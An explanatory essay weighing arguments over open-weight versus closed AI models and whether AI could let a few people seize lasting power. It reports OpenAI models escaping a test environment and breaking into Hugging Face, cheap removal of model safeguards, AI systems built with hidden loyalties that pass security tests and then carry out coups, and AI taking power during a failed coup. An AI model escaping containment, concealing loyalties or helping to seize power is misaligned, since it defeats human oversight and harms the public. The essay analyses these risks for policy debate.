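# Is open access to AI a matter of existential importance? The arguments on each side

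## What does it mean to call access to AI a matter of existential importance?

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether everyone should be able to download, run and alter the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. On 24 July 2026 a coalition including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on models that anyone can download. Four days later employees of the leading AI companies released another letter. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI capabilities could outpace human understanding and control, and asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing development.

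By early August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the first letter and more than 1,300 people the second, according to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026). The first letter concerns how widely existing models spread, and the second how fast a handful of companies build the next ones. It is possible to support both, as OpenAI did when it signed the first and endorsed the second. Neither letter uses the word "existential". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), wanted the employees to be blunter about existential risk, but he thought their restraint had helped to win so many signatures.

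Some people argue that the public must have full access to capable AI, because otherwise a few companies or governments could gain power that nobody can take back. Others reply that open release could lead to catastrophe. Still others think talk of existential stakes is overblown. Whether any of them is right depends on what counts as access and what "existential" means.

### What a holder of the weights can do

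A current AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a hosted service. Users of ChatGPT or Claude, for example, send text to a company's servers and get text back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July 2026.

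Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing hardware can run the model privately. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines instead of sending them to a hosted service, whose operator can monitor what users do. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who retrains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models too, but they restrict what customers may train on and keep the data on their own servers.

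Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons, but anyone who has the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove those refusals. Nobel and colleagues cite "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without its safeguards, and put the cost of removing such safeguards at under $200. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

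Lastly, the holder of a downloaded copy can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. The operator of a hosted service may raise its price, narrow what it permits or close it, and the user has no recourse. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how a provider's rules hindered the investigation of an attack in July 2026. Two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed models, but the safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an exploit like launching one. The staff then made progress with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

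People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the company that released it changes its mind. For the same reason, the company cannot undo a mistaken release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that a hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but that nobody can recall the copies already made. The developer also cannot make anyone install a repaired version.

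A person who has a model's weights can keep using that model but has no assurance of getting the next one. Without the training data and code, outsiders cannot retrain the model from scratch or rebuild it on a different design. Nobel and colleagues compare the attempt to recovering a recipe from a finished cake, and conclude that no engineer outside Meta could have used Llama 2's weights to build Llama 3.

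### Degrees of access

A developer has several options between keeping a model secret and releasing everything needed to rebuild it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, and Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Bengio and colleagues give examples of different levels. Google kept its Flamingo model to itself. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through an application. Anthropic lets other companies' software send requests to Claude 4, and OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 on its servers.

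Structured access falls in the middle of this range. Shevlane (2022) proposed the term in *Structured Access* for "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system. The developer decides who may use which capabilities, and tries to stop users from getting around the limits by altering or reverse-engineering the model. Shevlane wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while people went on using the safe ones. He thought the method worked best through cloud services, since limits are much harder to enforce on software running on a user's own machine.

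Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, come next. To make a model fully open source under the definition of the Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for the term, a developer must also supply the complete code and detailed information about the training data, and must let people use the system for any purpose. Most models that the press describes as open source don't meet this definition. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, for example, excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibits certain uses.

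For the question of power and danger, however, whether people can download a model matters more than what its licence allows. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence expressly prohibited it. The largest step on the scale is from the most generous hosted service to downloadable weights, because people who have the weights can use the model without the developer's permission. Open access here means that the general public has taken that step and can run, study and modify a capable model without the developer's continuing permission.

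The word "capable" is important in that definition because open models vary widely. Among the ten text-generating models that people downloaded most from Hugging Face in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. Few people fear the small ones. Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign the Open Weights letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), but even its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). The dispute is over current and future models at or near the frontier.

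### The strict and the loose sense of "existential"

The strict sense of "existential" comes from philosophy. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing well. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He counts extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia as such catastrophes.

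Permanent tyranny belongs under the last of these. Bostrom had already listed a repressive totalitarian world regime among his scenarios in 2002, before the current debate about AI. The reasoning is that people under such a regime might survive in great numbers and still lose nearly everything humanity could have become, because they could never change course. The loss depends on lock-in, which means that a situation has become practically impossible to reverse. A dictatorship that kills millions and falls after forty years is a horror, but it does not meet the definition unless it leaves humanity unable to recover.

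Some of the gravest warnings in the debate meet this demanding test only in part. Amodei's main fear is that authoritarian governments will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to impose extreme repression on their own people. Military superiority over the whole world could qualify if it really were permanent. Repression inside one country would not, as long as the rest of the world stayed free and the regime could still fall. His second fear, an attack with an engineered virus, would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to extinction or to a collapse without recovery. A pandemic that killed tens of millions would be a disaster but would not by itself meet the test.

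In ordinary speech "existential" means something closer to "decisive", so the meaning of the claim depends on whom access to AI is decisive for. Nobel and colleagues write of "potentially even existential risks to public safety and national security", which are not risks to humanity's whole future. Others describe similar stakes in different terms. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that in July 2026 a lobby group for start-ups told the White House, on behalf of 179 companies, that access to foreign open-weight models was a matter of commercial survival. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), an employee of Reflection, which develops open-weight models, presents them as a question of economic sovereignty and observes that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' use of AI through programming interfaces. At Brookings,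 the fear is that America will lose its leadership in AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes nearer to the strict sense when he describes the present choice as "AI authoritarianism or liberty", though he does not say that the authoritarianism would be permanent.

A government may have good reason to act on any of these serious concerns. But a bankrupt firm, a dependent industry or even a lost election leaves people alive and able to try again. Evidence that access to AI is decisive in the loose sense therefore does not by itself show that it is existential in the strict sense.

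### Three claims about access

People also confuse the importance of AI with the importance of access to it. Commenting on the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, said that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. Even if the higher figure were right, it would not show whether open-weight models add to the danger, because the disaster might come from a closed model inside a company's laboratory. The employees who signed the letter did not mention open weights.

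Once access itself is the subject, people make three separate claims:

- Open access is needed to avoid an existential catastrophe. This is the case from concentrated power: without public access, a few actors could gain lasting dominance through AI.
- Open release could cause an existential catastrophe, for instance by putting the means of a devastating attack into many hands.
- Neither is so, and access is an ordinary policy question about competition, security, cost and rights. This is the sceptical view.

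The first two claims are compatible. A person may believe both that withholding capable models invites tyranny and that releasing them invites disaster, and for that person, evidence for one danger does not remove the other. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Faggella, a supporter of *Pacing the Frontier*, who sees two terrible extremes, one of international tyranny and lock-in and the other of uncontrollable AI thrown "into the world in all directions."

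The claims also differ in strength. The claim that release *could* cause a catastrophe asserts a possibility, which can guide a decision only when someone estimates its probability. The claim that access is *needed* is much stronger, because it requires that lasting dominance is a real prospect, that public access would make it less likely, and that no other remedy would work as well. Amodei accepts something like the first of these and rejects the second. He fears permanent military superiority, but he thinks whether models have open weights is irrelevant to that fear, since the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army. An argument that goes straight from the danger of concentrated power to the need for open weights leaves out the step he disputes.

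For the same reason, critics who call the danger overstated need to say which danger they mean. One may find the fear of permanent tyranny far-fetched and still worry about engineered pandemics, while another may take the opposite view. The Brookings commentary sees "little to no supporting evidence" for the alleged security threat from Chinese open-weight models. It treats concentrated power as a real problem, but a familiar one, in which dominant firms capture their regulators and keep newcomers out. Only the Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* is fully sceptical, because it plays down both claims. It calls the risks of release "challenges to be worked out" and argues that what matters is who writes the rules.

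### What the label adds

People argue over the word "existential" because a stake accepted as existential tends to outweigh everything else. Bostrom made the reasoning explicit with a calculation. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time and each living for a century, 10^16 lives are still to come. Reducing the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Benefits such as cheaper software or a more competitive market count for very little by comparison.

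Applied to access, the reasoning looks like this. Let *p* be the amount by which releasing a model lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe, by making lock-in less likely, and *q* the amount by which it raises that probability, by enabling attacks or loss of control. Here *q* covers only the marginal risk, the harm that the release adds to what existing models, tools and information already allow. Let *V* be the value of humanity's future and *B* the balance of ordinary benefits and costs. The expected gain from release is then

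(*p* − *q*) × *V* + *B*.

The case from concentrated power requires *p* to be greater than *q*, and the case against release requires *q* to be greater than *p*. On the sceptical view, both are negligible and the decision should depend on *B*.

With Bostrom's figure for *V*, a difference between *p* and *q* of one in ten billion is worth as much as an ordinary benefit of a million lives. Nobody can estimate *p* or *q* nearly that precisely. If both sides may invoke *V*, its size no longer favours either, and the answer depends on which of two guesses is slightly larger. Some philosophers conclude that decision-makers should not multiply tiny, poorly supported probabilities by enormous values. Even if that goes too far, calling access "existential" cannot by itself settle the question, because it raises the stakes of error in both directions.

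A claim that one stake outweighs all others also calls for care because it is useful to anyone who wants a rule made or repealed, and the parties here stand to gain or lose money. The Hindustan Times points out that Meta's free models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business, and that Nvidia gains from having many small builders who all need chips. Anthropic's preferred measures are controls on chip exports, mandatory safety tests and action against distillation (training one model on another's answers), which favour those who already own the computing power. Financial interest does not always predict position, however. Google and OpenAI signed the Open Weights letter although, as Axios notes, both still depend on the same closed-model business as Anthropic. An interested party can also be right, so its argument has to be judged on its evidence.

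Anyone who calls access existential in the strict sense therefore needs to explain how the catastrophe would happen, why it would be irreversible, and how much the availability of model weights would change its probability. Advocates of open access usually begin their explanation with the distribution of power.

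## Why is wide access said to guard against concentrated power?

The argument from concentrated power predates the models it now concerns. On 11 December 2015, a group of researchers and investors announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory with pledges of $1 billion. OpenAI (2015) encouraged its researchers to publish their work, promised to share any patents with the world, and held that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", spread as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that sentence a day later with the ending "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

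OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, argued for wide access in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk wanted many AIs in the world rather than a few. Altman wanted everyone to have the technology, instead of "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". When Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would restrain a bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single, supremely powerful AI if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

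Altman claimed that wide access stops anyone from rising far above everyone else, and that it equips a well-meaning majority to deal with the rest. Later advocates have relied on both claims. His fear that a single AI or its owner would dominate comes close to an existential claim, though he did not say that this dominance would be permanent.

He also had a particular rival in mind, Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That is a reason to found a second laboratory, but it does not require giving the public anything.

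### The first replies

Alexander published his essay six days after OpenAI's announcement. He thought there was a harder question than the one about Dr. Evil, which was how to control a superhuman AI in the first place. Anybody who can use such an AI has already managed to control it. So he imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his design for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Because testing is slow, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can hope that the best researchers will join him and give him a lead. But if he publishes his designs as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the tests and switch the machine on. Alexander concluded that open publication lets the most careless developer determine how soon a superhuman AI is running.

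How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. If AI moves slowly from below human ability to above it, many groups will have roughly equal systems and time to correct them. The important question is then who controls those systems, and Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which a system about as smart as a cow in January surpasses human science by February. Giving everyone an AI would then achieve little, because nobody would have time to use one AI as a check on another.

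Alexander also questioned what exactly the founders feared. He argued that if a company gained power slowly, the government would probably act once the company was a quarter as powerful as the government. The company could avoid this only if its AI surpassed the US military too quickly for anyone to respond, and then publishing the research would give malicious people the same capability. Even if Google did secretly take over the world, Alexander thought this would be far less bad than the destruction of the human race.

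The last step is the weakest, because a permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe. His ranking therefore holds only if the new ruler turns out to be tolerable or removable. He argued that a monopoly on a decisive technology can be harmless by pointing to the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons and mostly failed to press its advantage. But that monopoly ended when the Russians stole the designs, so it is weak evidence about a monopoly that nobody can break.

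The essay soon reached OpenAI's founders. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, pointed Musk to it and asked for his counter-arguments, according to a message published by Internal Tech Emails. On 2 January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, argued that if progress comes in a sudden leap and safety takes extra work, open publication would help an unscrupulous owner of enough hardware to build a dangerous AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which released the exchange while defending itself against his lawsuit.

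Within about three weeks, two of the founders had privately replaced wide access to AI with wide benefit from it. But people who receive a technology's benefits from whoever controls it can become more dependent on that controller. The new reading did not address the founders' original worry that a single entity would become far more powerful than everyone else.

Others outside the company still held the older idea. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, defended a call for open-source AI because he wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement among AI safety researchers and said it was justified to fear that a few people would build artificial general intelligence and determine its values.

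### Bostrom's balance of effects

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the fullest early analysis. It separated the problem of making an advanced AI do what its designers intend from the political problem of getting the people it empowers to serve the common good. Bostrom used "openness" to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected that once everyone had the same code, who led would depend on computing power and data. Downloadable weights go further than anything he considered, because the recipient does not have to pay for training.

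Bostrom accepted the founders' main point that a single developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI if many developers stay close together. But he also described a situation, seldom mentioned by advocates, in which openness would make capture by a small group more likely. In a closed world, each group must make every discovery itself, which strongly favours large organisations. If knowledge is shared, hardware is plentiful and only one last insight is missing, a handful of people may supply it and pull ahead of everyone else.

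His larger objection concerned the race between developers. Making an AI safe might take six months of extra work after the rest is finished, or make the AI run a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead can accept either and stay ahead. In a close race, a less careful developer would overtake it, and the more competitors there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

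He also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Competition among humans did little to protect other hominid species. Developers who work from the same published code may also build AIs with the same flaw. And some technologies may favour attack over defence. If anyone can cheaply engineer a destructive microorganism and defending against it is prohibitively expensive, every additional independent actor makes its release more likely. Bostrom therefore saw some value in a "singleton", a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top, and openness makes a singleton less likely.

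On balance, Bostrom tentatively judged that openness about science and code would increase existential risk, even when he considered only its political effects. He favoured openness about safety methods, goals and plans. In the notation used earlier, he accepted that *p* is greater than zero and argued that *q* is greater still, but he put no numbers on either. His conclusion depends heavily on how one regards the singleton, a world authority without rivals. Bostrom counted it as a protection against technologies that favour attack, and he noted that it could express the wishes of many people or only a few. But a singleton would also be extremely hard to remove if it turned bad, and this is the outcome that advocates of open access most want to prevent.

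He anticipated OpenAI's later history when he remarked that a laboratory might share its work early, when it has little to lose, and stop sharing at the critical time. If a laboratory can reverse its policy, outsiders have no reason to treat the policy as a commitment to share advanced AI.

### Howard's argument against licensing

By 2023 legislators were considering rules for developing the most capable models, and the dispute moved from what one laboratory should publish to what the law should allow. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 6 July 2023) proposed safety standards, backed either by an authority with power to punish violations or by licences for deploying, and potentially for developing, frontier models. Its 24 authors worked at universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though neither they nor their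 employers necessarily endorsed every claim in the paper.

The abstract of *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) describes three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and it is hard to stop a model's capabilities from spreading. The last matters most for open release. Far more people have the means to misuse a frontier model than to build one, so the authors conclude in their GovAI summary, *Frontier AI Regulation*, that non-proliferation is "essential for safety". They call the open release of less capable models an important public good, but ask for greater caution and restraint at the frontier.

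Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, answered four days later. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, had started out as a critical reviewer of the paper. Two of its authors gave him advance copies, and a third, Yo Shavit, helped him strengthen his objections. "Dislightenment" is his word for a retreat from the Enlightenment's trust in giving everyone education, the vote and technology. His argument runs as follows:

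1. Nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself. Like a computer or a pen, it serves whatever purpose its user has, and the user can retrain it for new ones.
2. If the law insists on safe models, developers must therefore keep the models to themselves and offer the public a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.
3. Full access is worth far more than the service, because those who have it can fine-tune the model, study its inner workings and change its weights.
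4. Better AI helps people to build better AI, for example by improving the training data and the design of the next model.
5. People with full access therefore pull further and further ahead. Licensing adds to their lead, since a newcomer needs permission to build anything as good as the best existing model.
6. So great an advantage attracts those who want power. They will pay to train models of their own, steal existing ones, or work their way into the companies and government departments that control access.
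7. The result is hard and perhaps impossible to reverse. History, Howard wrote, shows that only violence undoes such differences in power, and against AI-assisted surveillance even violence may fail.

This is an existential argument in the strict sense because its final step is lock-in. Howard feared that society would be destroyed or return to feudalism, with an elite holding the computing power.

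His starting point is right about guarantees, since anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, as the badLlama case showed. But the public loses access to all capable models only if the law requires a guarantee. A regulator could instead assess how much danger each model adds and allow the release of those that add little. Anderljung and colleagues wanted restraint for one class of models, and nothing in their summary would have kept the public from using the rest.

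Howard's account of how companies get ahead also suggests that open release would only partly guard against concentrated power. He observed that Google has more data than anyone else, designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. It would keep these advantages even if every model were public. And if AI speeds up AI research, a company with more computing power can get more out of the same open model than a company with less.

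Howard's fear of monopoly is also in tension with his belief that restrictions cannot work. He argued that people will copy weights whatever the law says, that hundreds of companies could afford to train their own model, and that volunteers could train one together over the internet on the graphics chips in their gaming computers. His list of the future "haves" includes big companies, governments, organised crime and everyone who downloads stolen weights from the darknet. If so many people obtain the model, no small elite has it to itself. Howard can reply that the law-abiding public would be left out, which would be unjust and possibly dangerous. That danger would still differ from the lasting rule of a few.

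### Two cases and a missing comparison

Howard did not claim to know how powerful AI would become, but he argued that licensing it would be a mistake either way. If AI hits a limit and remains an important but ordinary technology, licences would be unnecessary and might let the regulated companies capture their regulator. He thought that a shame, "but we can live with it". If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licences would put it in the hands of a few and lead to disaster.

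In decision theory this is known as a dominance argument. One option dominates another if it does at least as well whatever turns out to be true, and better in at least one case. To establish that, one has to compare both options in each case:

| | Licensing | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains an ordinary technology | Unnecessary, with some regulatory capture | Ordinary benefits; liability law deals with misuse |
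| AI becomes immensely powerful | A few holders dominate everyone else | Disputed: the majority protects society, or someone destroys it |

The conclusion depends on the disputed entry. Suppose that AI does become immensely powerful, and let *L* be the probability of an existential catastrophe under licensing and *O* the probability under open access. Steps 1 to 7 are reasons to think that *L* is high, but to recommend open access, Howard also needs *O* to be lower than *L*. As an invented example, let *L* be 30%. If *O* is 10%, Howard is right to recommend open access. If *O* is 50%, licensing is the better policy, even though a 30% risk is dreadful.

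He did offer reasons for optimism about open access. He wrote that most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use AI to create and to protect. The world's experts on computer security and biological weapons could all use the full power of AI to study the threats. If an AI can find a weak point in infrastructure, defenders can use AI to find it first. His example is a benchtop DNA printer that could help someone make a pathogen, and he conceded that securing every such printer would be "a big job".

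This argument is a more detailed version of Altman's answer to Dr. Evil. It is persuasive where defenders can repair a weakness about as fast as attackers can exploit it. But where one easy attack can do irreversible damage, as with Bostrom's microorganism, the good intentions of other users do not help. The offence-defence balance therefore matters more than the number of well-meaning people, and Howard did not show that this balance favours defence in the cases that could end in catastrophe.

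He also set aside the possibility that worried Alexander most. He argued that models only calculate, so they cannot cause harm until someone uses them, and "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against this, because the OpenAI models did their damage during testing. But OpenAI keeps its best models closed, so the episode is a reason to supervise development and does not show that closed weights are safer.

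The division into two cases also leaves out a third, in which an AI could help a small group kill a great many people but is far too limited to give its owners control over everyone else. Anderljung and colleagues were writing about something like this when they defined frontier models by "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". In that case, licensing could prevent real harm and would not lead to the tyranny Howard warns of.

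Cullen O'Keefe, one of the paper's lead authors, made a similar objection. He recalled that at an online seminar in July 2023, he and his colleagues pressed Howard on whether he would still release an AI system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb than the vote. Howard answered that AI is not like an atom bomb. O'Keefe thought that opinion was reasonable but didn't settle what the right policy would be if Howard was wrong. He agreed with Howard that there should be a presumption in favour of open source, but thought Howard and his allies had become attached to one way of distributing power without thinking through its limits.

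O'Keefe also defended the paper against Howard's claim that he had not seen anyone mention the power gap between those with full access and everyone else. O'Keefe said that the paper acknowledged each of Howard's major points on page 31, and that his own first main publication in the field had been about excessively centralised power. In January 2024 two other authors, Anderljung and Korinek (2024), named power concentration among the potential harms of AI. O'Keefe conceded that the paper should have discussed power concentration more, and said Howard's essay had made people think more clearly about the trade-offs.

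O'Keefe answered only part of Howard's challenge. He gave good grounds for keeping an AI closed if it resembles a bomb, but he did not show that a licensing authority could control the companies that would then hold such AIs.

### The case in 2026

Business leaders brought a milder version of the argument to Washington in 2026. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Microsoft and 24 other organisations wrote that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They warned that relying on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure and "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers".

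They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", such as the difficulty of tracing modified versions. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, that defenders need models of comparable ability, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They therefore suggested that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in, which supports their point about defenders, at least in computer security.

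These claims are about competition and security, and the signatories do not predict that anyone will gain lasting dominance. When they write that customers fear becoming "locked into a single provider", they mean that a business could not easily switch suppliers, which is very different from a population being permanently unable to change its rulers. They ask policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared data and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions, which are modest requests compared with Howard's fears.

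Other signatories besides Nvidia and Meta also had money at stake. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, Mistral and Reflection develop them, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that can build on them. According to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026), the letter, which mentions neither China nor Moonshot, appeared a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, when officials were raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which also signed, are non-profits with a long record of supporting open source. The people behind the opposing proposal had interests too. Howard pointed out that many of those who wrote the 2023 paper had connections to OpenAI and Google, and a licensing system could have shielded both companies from new competitors.

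Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, focuses on people living under dictatorships. His November 2026 article in Journal of Democracy, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI to help her. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. She may not even be able to subscribe, because hosted services generally require a credit card from a bank the provider trusts. With a downloaded model, she can work in private and nobody can cut her off. Gladstein concludes that the end of open weights would be "a catastrophe for human rights, journalism, and democracy".

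Gladstein's evidence is first-hand but anecdotal. Over the past year his organisation has equipped dozens of rights advocates with AI assistants, and he has seen activists build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He does not say how many of them used open-weight models, and he concedes that the models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. His argument supports access to a reasonably capable private model. It gives no reason to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, so a government could accept his argument and still restrict the most dangerous systems.

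Gladstein accuses the top American AI companies of opposing open weights, but Google and OpenAI appear on the longer list of signatories that Microsoft later published. He also shows, perhaps unintentionally, that the supply of open models depends on few people. When Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, a post he later returned to, people in the industry feared that American support for open weights might dwindle.

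He says liberty and democracy are at stake, but he does not claim that humanity's whole future depends on them. To make his case existential in the strict sense, someone would have to show that private access to AI could decide whether a dictatorship eventually falls or lasts for ever. But the dictatorship could download the same models and would probably have far more computing power to run them.

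## Could AI let a few people take power and keep it?

A dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, police to make arrests, workers to produce wealth and officials to tax it, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Concentrated power is an existential risk in the strict sense only if AI could permanently remove this check.

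*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how a human security force makes a government depend on its population. The government cannot badly mistreat the force, or the part of society its members come from, because the force could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. If AI did their work, the government would no longer face either risk. It could also watch far more people far more closely, and perhaps predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on it.

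The argument assumes that AI and robots can replace nearly everyone a ruler depends on. Partial automation weakens the limit this dependence places on his power, but doesn't remove it. A ruler who needs a thousand loyal officers instead of a hundred thousand has an easier task, but he still has to find people who will serve him.

### Coups with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a very small group, or even one person, could seize power without human supporters. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

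The person seizing power may already be in command, such as a president or general who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He may start with a respectable reason, since a rival state may be automating its forces too. But the designers of any military AI must decide whose orders it follows. If it obeys whoever is at the top of the chain of command, an unlawful order no longer passes through anyone who could refuse it. Designers could train the AI to reject such orders, as a good officer would, but that safeguard would depend on who controls the training.

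Someone without public office could instead make an AI secretly loyal to him. The head of an AI company might train a model that serves customers normally but acts for him when an opportunity arises. Davidson and his co-authors imagine military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. Today, this would probably require the help or silence of many engineers. It would become easier if AI took over AI research, because a model with a hidden loyalty could build the same loyalty into its successor.

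A group could also gain a decisive advantage by keeping the best AI to itself. Senior people in a company or government might have sole use of systems that surpass any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could use these systems to build up their power until they could stage a coup. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) mentions that Davidson also studies how quickly AI might improve. The danger is greatest in the kind of sudden leap that worried Alexander, because a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

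A plotter could combine these methods, and he might not need military force. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Davidson also discusses democratic backsliding, in which a leader weakens courts, elections and other restraints from within. Such a leader normally needs civil servants and police officers to cooperate at each step. AI that did their jobs would make him less dependent on them long before he had an automated army.

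All these plans require AI that does what the plotter wants, and developers cannot yet guarantee that, as OpenAI found when its models broke into Hugging Face. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for disobedient AI to take power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI with the means of seizing power and cannot easily use other people to supervise it. A failed human coup could therefore leave AI in power instead of leading back to normal government.

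### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if nobody plotted to take it. The economy mostly serves people because people do most of the work and most of the buying. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody will pay for their work. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

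Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all of this work. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that hands decisions to AI. Young people have less reason to train for jobs that they expect AI to take, so firms come to need the AI even more. Wages shrink, and ordinary consumers lose power unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Governments begin to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less to gain from educating their citizens or listening to them. Companies that profit from the change can spend money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

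People might not notice at first that they had lost power. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable, perhaps with a basic income from the state, but no longer steer the economy or the government. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The researchers count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if living standards do not fall, because humanity could no longer choose its own future. They also warn that the beneficiaries might not be human. For example, a board of directors that follows AI advice it cannot check may lose control of its company while formally remaining in charge.

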